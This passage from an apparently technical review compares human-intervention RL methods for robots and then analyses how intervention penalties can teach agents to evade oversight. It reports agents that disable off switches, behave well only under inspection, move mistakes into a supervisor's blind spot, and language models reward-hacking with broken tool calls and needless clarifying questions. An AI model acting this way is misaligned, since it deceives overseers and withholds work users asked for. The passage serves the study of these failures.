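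Q-OIL did best, and its copying term made it faster and more consistent on the longer task. HG-DAgger made some progress, but Teegavarapu and colleagues think its reliance on poor corrections limited it. RLIF and HIL-SERL failed to learn either task within the budget.

HIL-SERL has no intervention penalty, so the penalty can't be the only reason RLIF failed in this test. Of the six methods, only RLIF and HIL-SERL neither copy the operator's actions directly nor give them a bonus. With so few steps, directly steering the policy towards the operator's actions may matter more than anything the critic can learn. The ablation in *Res-HIL* is consistent with this, since removing the copying term hurt performance far more than removing the penalty.

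The budget also favours methods that learn quickly at the start. At ten commands a second, 12,000 steps take 20 minutes, much less than HIL-SERL's developers usually allowed. The test shows that RLIF learned too slowly with these people, but not how well it would have performed with more training.

Teegavarapu and colleagues also used simulated supervisors of varying skill. When the supervisor always succeeded, most methods learned well, and HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL's lead was widest with the weakest supervisors. Luo and colleagues found the same pattern in 2023 when they compared RLIF with HG-DAgger. Both results support learning from a takeover without assuming that the correction is good, but they don't show whether a bonus or a penalty works better.

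### Q-OIL on real robots

One person supervised three tasks on a real robot arm: putting a pen in a bowl, inserting a peg and unbuttoning a shirt. Training lasted up to 10,000 steps per task. Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50 per cent higher than those of the other reinforcement learning methods, and it required almost 30 per cent less human effort. It also averaged about 90 per cent more successes per 1,000 steps.

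Two further tasks needed two arms and started from a pretrained vision-language-action model. Q-OIL kept the model frozen and learned a small correction to its movements. Q-OIL was compared with BC+RL, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the bonus and the second critic.

| Task | BC+RL success | Q-OIL success | BC+RL steps under human control | Q-OIL steps under human control |
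|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 0% | 50% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube | 30% | 70% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The bottle result comes from 30 test attempts and is too large to be luck in testing. The coffee result comes from ten attempts per method, and there could be a more than one in ten chance of two equally good policies differing by four successes. The account of the bottle task describes one training run of each method, with 36 takeovers for BC+RL and 17 for Q-OIL, and another run might have gone differently by chance.

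### RLIF as a baseline elsewhere

Many recent experiments, such as those in *Res-HIL*, *ReF-HIL* and *ROVE*, do not include RLIF among their baselines. Apart from the work on RIFT, two studies include RLIF, and their results differ. The table adds the 2023 peg experiment for comparison.

| Test | Supervisor | Task reward for RLIF | Longest episode | Training budget | RLIF's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
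| Luo and colleagues, real peg | A person | None | 50 steps | 20 minutes | 20 of 20 trials |
| Korkmaz and Bıyık, four simulated tasks | Simulated, using MILE's own model | None | 1,000 steps | As many interventions as MILE received in 15 episodes | Level with MILE on peg insertion, unreliable on the rest |
| Zhang and colleagues, simulated cabinet | People choose when, a trained policy steers | None | 50 steps | More than 3,000 steps | Rapid decline after about 3,000 steps |
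| Zhang and colleagues, simulated boxes | People choose when, a trained policy steers | 10 for success | 200 steps | Shared by all methods | About 50% |
| Teegavarapu and colleagues, Lift and Can | Four people | Unclear | About 400 steps on Can | 8,000 and 12,000 steps | Failed to learn |

In the later studies, the penalty did best on the box task, where only GAINS beat RLIF. HIL-SERL reached about 27 per cent, Sirius about 19, and AWAC about 31. AWAC copies recorded actions, giving more weight to those its critic rates highly.

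All the methods shared HIL-SERL's network design and replay buffers, and RLIF also had a reward for success. The RLIF baseline was therefore close to HIL-SERL with an intervention penalty added, and its success rate was 23 points higher than HIL-SERL's. This is some of the clearest evidence that a penalty can help when the robot also has a task reward. However, Zhang and colleagues gave RLIF a penalty for safety violations too, and if HIL-SERL lacked one, that could explain part of the gap.

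AWAC, which copies the corrections, learned fastest on the easier tasks of picking up a cube and opening a cabinet, and it matched GAINS in the end. The corrections came from a trained policy that steered reliably, which suits a method that copies them.

Korkmaz and Bıyık ran RLIF without any recorded demonstrations, while Luo and colleagues always put some in the buffer beforehand. RLIF's unreliable results would make sense if its 2023 results had depended largely on those demonstrations. But Korkmaz and Bıyık also used very little data, and they suggest that there were too few samples for reinforcement learning. When they gave RLIF five expert demonstrations on a drawer-opening task, it still did worse than MILE did with none. MILE again did much better in a longer run of 20 episodes on two of the tasks, where both methods had about the same amount of data.

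Their RLIF agent also started from a clone of the same weak policy as the other methods, which may help reinforcement learning less than it helps imitation. A new critic's estimates are close to arbitrary, so the first updates can ruin a cloned policy before the critic has learned which of the policy's actions were good.

### How fair the comparisons are

In each of these studies, researchers were testing their own method, as they were in the 2023 paper that introduced RLIF. This affects which settings and supervisors they chose, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

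The tuning in Korkmaz and Bıyık's study was uneven. RLIF used the same learning rate, discount and number of updates on all three robot-arm tasks. For MILE, the intervention cost c varied between tasks from 60 to 150, and the spread of the probability function from 75 to 200. HG-DAgger also had a different learning rate for each task. RLIF might have done better with similar tuning, though its settings were close to those its developers used.

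The choice of supervisor may have favoured GAINS in the box test. Zhang and colleagues trained the policies that made the corrections, and they used GAINS itself to train them for the two hardest tasks, the boxes and straightening a rope. GAINS also had its clearest lead in simulation on these two tasks. All methods received corrections from the same source, but an agent trained with GAINS may learn more easily from another GAINS agent's movements. Repeating the tests with a corrective policy trained in a different way would settle this.

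Their real-robot scores come from the last ten training episodes, and any episode with an intervention counts as a failure. A nervous operator can therefore lower a method's score by intervening when the robot would have succeeded. Neither this study nor that of Teegavarapu and colleagues reports hiding from the operators which method was training.

The comparison with RLIF depends heavily on whether the RLIF baseline also received the task reward. Teegavarapu and colleagues write that all methods used the same reward definitions, which suggests that it did, but they describe RLIF only as giving a negative reward before an intervention. They also don't report the penalty's size.

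RLIF could have struggled whether it was trained on the penalty alone or with a success reward as well. With the penalty alone, the robot had no reason to pick up the can unless people intervened when it stood still. With a success reward of 1 and RLIF's usual penalty of 1, a robot that still needs a takeover on most attempts can do better by idling. Zhang and colleagues used the same penalty with a success reward of 10, which gives the robot much more reason to try. The different ratio of reward to penalty might explain why RLIF beat HIL-SERL on the boxes but not on Lift and Can, and rerunning RLIF with a smaller penalty would be an easy test.

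### Why the 2023 arm learned and the 2026 one didn't

More training can't explain RLIF's success on the real peg task. The 20 minutes of training included resets and computation, so the real arm learned from no more steps than the simulated arm did on Can, and probably from far fewer. It also had to work from camera images, while the simulated arm received the exact positions of objects on Lift and Can. The recordings it started from were no better, with five imperfect attempts compared to the simulated arm's 10 to 20 demonstrations.

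The length of the task is a more likely explanation. The peg arm had at most five seconds per attempt, and the peg was already in its gripper. On Can, the arm has to find the can, grasp it, carry it and let go, so it can fail at more points. Each attempt also uses more of the budget. At 400 steps per attempt, the 12,000-step budget allows only 30 attempts. HIL-SERL's failure on the same tasks fits this explanation, because a long task slows a critic that learns from success as well as one that learns from interventions.

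But short episodes alone don't guarantee success. RLIF without a task reward still declined on the cabinet task, where episodes were as short as in the peg task. Luo and colleagues stopped training once the peg arm succeeded in every trial. If they had continued, it might have declined too, or it might have stayed stable because a skilled operator interrupted every delay. Nobody has published a longer run of the peg experiment.

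The operators may also have mattered. Someone who knows that the robot learns from the moment of a takeover can step in promptly and for consistent reasons, whereas participants in the 2026 study often waited until progress had stalled. The learners' settings also differed, with four updates per step on the 2023 arm and ten in the 2026 study.

Of these differences, only the task reward has been tested on its own, in the cabinet experiment. To separate the effects of the others, the same people would need to supervise RLIF on both a short insertion task and a long pick-and-place task, using the same code and continuing training well past the arm's first success.

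## What the penalty teaches an agent about its supervisor

How readily operators intervene varies from person to person and can also depend on the robot's behaviour. This matters because RLIF penalises the intervention, which is only a proxy for the robot's mistake.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer interventions

The argument that the penalty can teach the wrong lesson has four premises:

1. The agent's reward depends on whether the supervisor intervenes, not on whether the agent made a mistake.
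2. Apart from false alarms, an intervention requires the agent to make a mistake and the supervisor to notice it and decide to act.
3. Training favours actions that lead to fewer interventions, for whatever reason.
4. Some of the agent's actions change how likely the supervisor is to notice a mistake or act on it.

Training therefore favours those actions too, even if they prevent no mistakes. Suppose the peg arm can approach the hole from the left, in plain view, or from the right, where the gripper blocks the operator's view.

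| Approach | Chance of a mistake | Chance that the operator notices and acts | Chance of an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| From the right | 40% | 30% | 12% |

The penalty favours the right, where the arm makes twice as many mistakes. If the operator caught 90 per cent of mistakes on both sides, the intervention rates would be 18 per cent on the left and 36 per cent on the right, and the penalty would favour the left.

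The first three premises describe how RLIF works, so the argument depends mainly on the fourth. Luo and colleagues assume that interventions correlate with bad behaviour. This may be true when training starts, but training selects for behaviour that draws few interventions, which can weaken the correlation.

There is some evidence that a robot can delay its supervisor's interventions. In Zhang and colleagues' USB test, a blocked view may have done so. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to step in when progress stalls, so an arm that kept appearing to make progress might also delay a takeover. Neither study tested whether a robot learns to cause such delays.

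The agent would not need a concept of a supervisor. It would only have to try both approaches often enough for the critic's estimates to reflect the difference. The arm would settle wherever penalties were rare, much as the lander studied by Pronovost and colleagues stayed away from the ground.

### Agents that ignore interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines how a person can interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to prevent or seek interruptions. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts down the robot outside and carries it in, so it gets no reward. If the robot learns from these shutdowns as part of the task, its average reward for carrying is only 0.5, so it learns to stay indoors, even though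 carrying boxes is the more important job.

Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy instead of a feature of the world. The agent acts on the mixture

θI(s)π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θI(s))π(a|s),

where π is its own policy, π_INT is the policy that the operator imposes, and I(s) is the probability that state s calls for an interruption. The factor θ limits how often interruptions take effect. It starts below 1 and rises towards 1, because a robot that always stopped in the rain would never find out what carrying a box in the rain leads to.

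An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy still tends towards the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether a learning method qualifies depends on what it bootstraps from:

- Q-learning uses the target r + γ max Q(s', a'), where the maximum is over all actions a' in the next state. It makes no difference which action the operator imposed there, so Q-learning qualifies.
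- Sarsa uses r + γQ(s', a'), where a' is the action that actually came next. If the operator imposed that action, Sarsa learns the value of being interrupted, so it doesn't qualify.

Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa by drawing the next action a' from the agent's own policy instead. The critics in RLIF and HIL-SERL already bootstrap this way.

The proofs cover small, finite problems that the agent explores without limit, and they assume that the designer has written a correct task reward. A further proof covers an idealised agent that no computer could run. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a high-scoring policy could also qualify.

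### How different algorithms respond to oversight

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the theory to any case where the agent carries out a different action from the one its policy selected. It distinguishes two ways an agent can avoid such changes. The agent can steer towards states with weaker oversight, for example by disabling an off switch, or adopt a policy that passes the supervisor's checks.

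In the main test, an agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, both of which have a flaw it can exploit. Doing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real attempt and the agent earns −3.

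| Algorithm | Task it chooses | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in reality | Reward for the chosen task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, corrected Sarsa | Real | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it, and the supervisor aborts | −3 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits the flaw | Would try to exploit it | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Does the task properly | Exploits the flaw | 3 |

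All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended this way. Evolution strategies, which search for policies using only total reward, found the highest-reward policy, and it behaves well only under inspection. Langlois and Everitt say the lowest-scoring agents are arguably the best to have, because their failures make the flaw in the reward obvious.

However, ignoring changes to one's actions has a drawback. In another test, the agent could drink whisky that made many of its later moves random. Q-learning and corrected Sarsa, which left an off switch alone, drank the whisky. The other two algorithms avoided it but disabled the switch.

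These results also depend on which action the program records. At step 30 of the peg episode, the policy would have kept pressing, but the operator lifted the peg. If the program records the lift, the critic learns what lifting does. If it records the press, the peg appears to rise after a press, and the operator's response becomes part of how the environment responds to pressing. Langlois and Everitt point out that even Q-learning would then account for the intervention and learn to avoid the whisky. RLIF records the human's action, as safe interruptibility requires.

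### Why a penalty removes the indifference

Q-learning ignores an imposed action, but RLIF's learner still responds to interventions because the step before each one gets a reward of −1, which enters the target through the reward term r.

The warehouse shows the effect if it has a back door that the operator can't see. Suppose rain damages the robot, and the task reward doesn't measure the damage. Leaving out discounting and the walk outside, the robot learns these values:

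| Learner | Carry, front door | Carry, back door | Sort indoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, task reward only | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Sarsa, task reward only | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Q-learning, with a penalty of 1 per shutdown | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |

With the task reward alone, Q-learning favours neither door. Adding the penalty makes it favour the back door, as Sarsa does.

A better learning rule can't remove the agent's incentive to avoid interventions, because RLIF trains the agent through that incentive. An agent indifferent to interventions would learn nothing from the penalty, so the designer has to give up some indifference to get the training signal.

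*Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021) adds a penalty to a driving reward one step later than RLIF does, at the first step under human control, where the recorded action is the human's. A one-step critic that bootstraps from the policy's own action would pass little of this penalty back to the agent's earlier steps, at least until the policy came to act like the human. The agent would stay closer to indifferent about intervention, but only because the penalty fell on the human's correction.

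### How much scope a robot has

A small robot policy has few ways to influence its supervisor. The peg arm's cameras sit near its gripper, so it may never see the operator, and it can't disconnect the operator's mouse. It can affect only what the operator sees of its movements. RLIF's simulated supervisor has no view to block, but a policy could exploit consistent errors in the supervisor's value function as it could a human's blind spot.

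The agent also has to encounter the benefit of evading intervention during training. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes a simulated agent that could disable the button a human used to interrupt it. When the human didn't use the button until after training, the agent never disabled it, even though 50 presses cut its total reward from 9,967 to 5,655. An RLIF agent experiences interventions throughout training, but it can learn to evade them only if its own actions sometimes change the operator's response.

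An operator who sees the arm blocking the view can also take over because of it, which penalises the evasion itself. *Parenting* (2019) relies on a similar effect in an agent that learns from human judgements of short clips of its behaviour. In 100 trials, the agent never pressed a button that disabled interruptions. The paper's explanation is that the human would never favour a clip of the agent avoiding an interruption, and that the agent loses no reward if an episode ends early. This protection depends on the human recognising the evasion.

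A task reward further limits the incentive to hide mistakes, but only if it measures their effects. Suppose a peg in its hole earns 1 and every mistake on the way means failure. With a penalty of c and no discounting, the expected return is 0.8 − 0.18c for the approach from the left and 0.6 − 0.12c for the approach from the right, which hides mistakes better. The agent then does better from the right only if c is above 3.3. If the mistakes merely scratch the rim and the peg still goes in, both approaches earn the full task reward, and any penalty favours the approach from the right.

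The cap on penalised takeovers in *Res-HIL* also limits the incentive, because avoiding a takeover beyond the cap earns the agent nothing extra.

Without the penalty, the agent may come to rely on its supervisor to rescue it. In *HAIM-DRL* (2024), a driving agent trained without a mechanism to minimise interventions tended to drive straight at the road boundary and succeeded in only 2 per cent of tests.

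### The closest experiments

No published experiment appears to have measured whether an intervention penalty teaches an agent to influence its supervisor. Langlois and Everitt note the nearest case, in the Atari work of Saunders and colleagues, where the agent learned to produce inputs that defeated the classifier blocking its actions. Defeating the classifier could also have raised the agent's game score, so the penalty may not have caused this behaviour.

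*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested two related problems in separate grids. In one, a cell on the way to the goal has a 50% chance of stopping the agent for the rest of the episode, and a button on a longer route disables this interruption. A2C, which learns from its current policy's behaviour, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, did not. In the other grid, taking a shortcut loses the agent 30 points only when a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in half the episodes, and the agent can see whether it is there. Neither algorithm learned to stay off the shortcut when the supervisor was absent.

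Rainbow thus behaved as intended when supervision changed its actions, but not when supervision changed its reward, as RLIF's penalty does. Leike and colleagues had to keep Rainbow's target to a single step, because a three-step target made it respond to changes in its actions, as Sarsa does, and it quickly learned to avoid the whisky in their version of that test.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) ran the shortcut test with language models. Without training on the task, four large models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present. Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models by reinforcement learning. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, reached an average reward of about 40, or about 25 if the 30-point penalty applied in every episode.

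These averages suggest that the model learned to behave differently under supervision. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, minus one per step. An agent that always took the shortcut would lose another 15 on average, so it could not average more than 35. An agent that took the shortcut only in unsupervised episodes would have a 15-point gap between its two averages, as this model did. The figures are approximate, and the run stopped before training fully converged.

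With smaller models, Çağatan and Zhao also tried a method that assigns credit to individual steps, and it did not change the result. Better credit assignment can't help much when the shortcut earns more reward.

In both studies, the agent could see whether a supervisor was present but could not change that. A more direct test would be to train the same agent with and without the penalty under a simulated supervisor with a blind spot, and check whether the penalty moves mistakes into the blind spot.

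### Users who interrupt language-model agents

People who work with coding agents also interrupt them. In one example from *SWE-chat* (2026), a user asked for a change to a README file, the agent began running installation commands, and the user stopped it and repeated the request. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) classifies stopping an agent before it finishes its turn as pushback, along with corrections and rejections. Neither paper uses interruptions as a reward, and there appears to be no first-hand report of a developer using them as a negative reward.

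Developers train agents on similar signals. Suhr and Artzi converted users' real-time approval or disapproval into rewards for an instruction-following agent, and its accuracy rose by 15.4 percentage points. The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents simply by talking* describes a system that learns from users' follow-up messages and treats a repeated question as a sign of dissatisfaction.

The most relevant first-hand account comes from Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe training its Composer model on users' responses, with a new version as often as every five hours. They report two ways in which the model learned to avoid negative rewards:

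- The training program discarded examples with invalid tool calls, which are badly formed commands to read files or run programs. Composer learned to produce them on tasks where it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted.
- Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

The broken tool calls kept failures out of the training data, much as a robot's mistakes would go unpenalised if its supervisor couldn't see them. The unnecessary questions are more like hovering, since they gave the user less to object to without getting the work done. The account doesn't report how often either behaviour occurred, and the rewards came from several signals, so it can't show what a penalty for interruptions alone would do.

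Jackson and colleagues argue that if the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it is a better model. In these two cases, the reward didn't. They fixed the first by counting broken tool calls as failures. The second showed up in their monitoring as a falling rate of edits, and they changed the reward to stop it.
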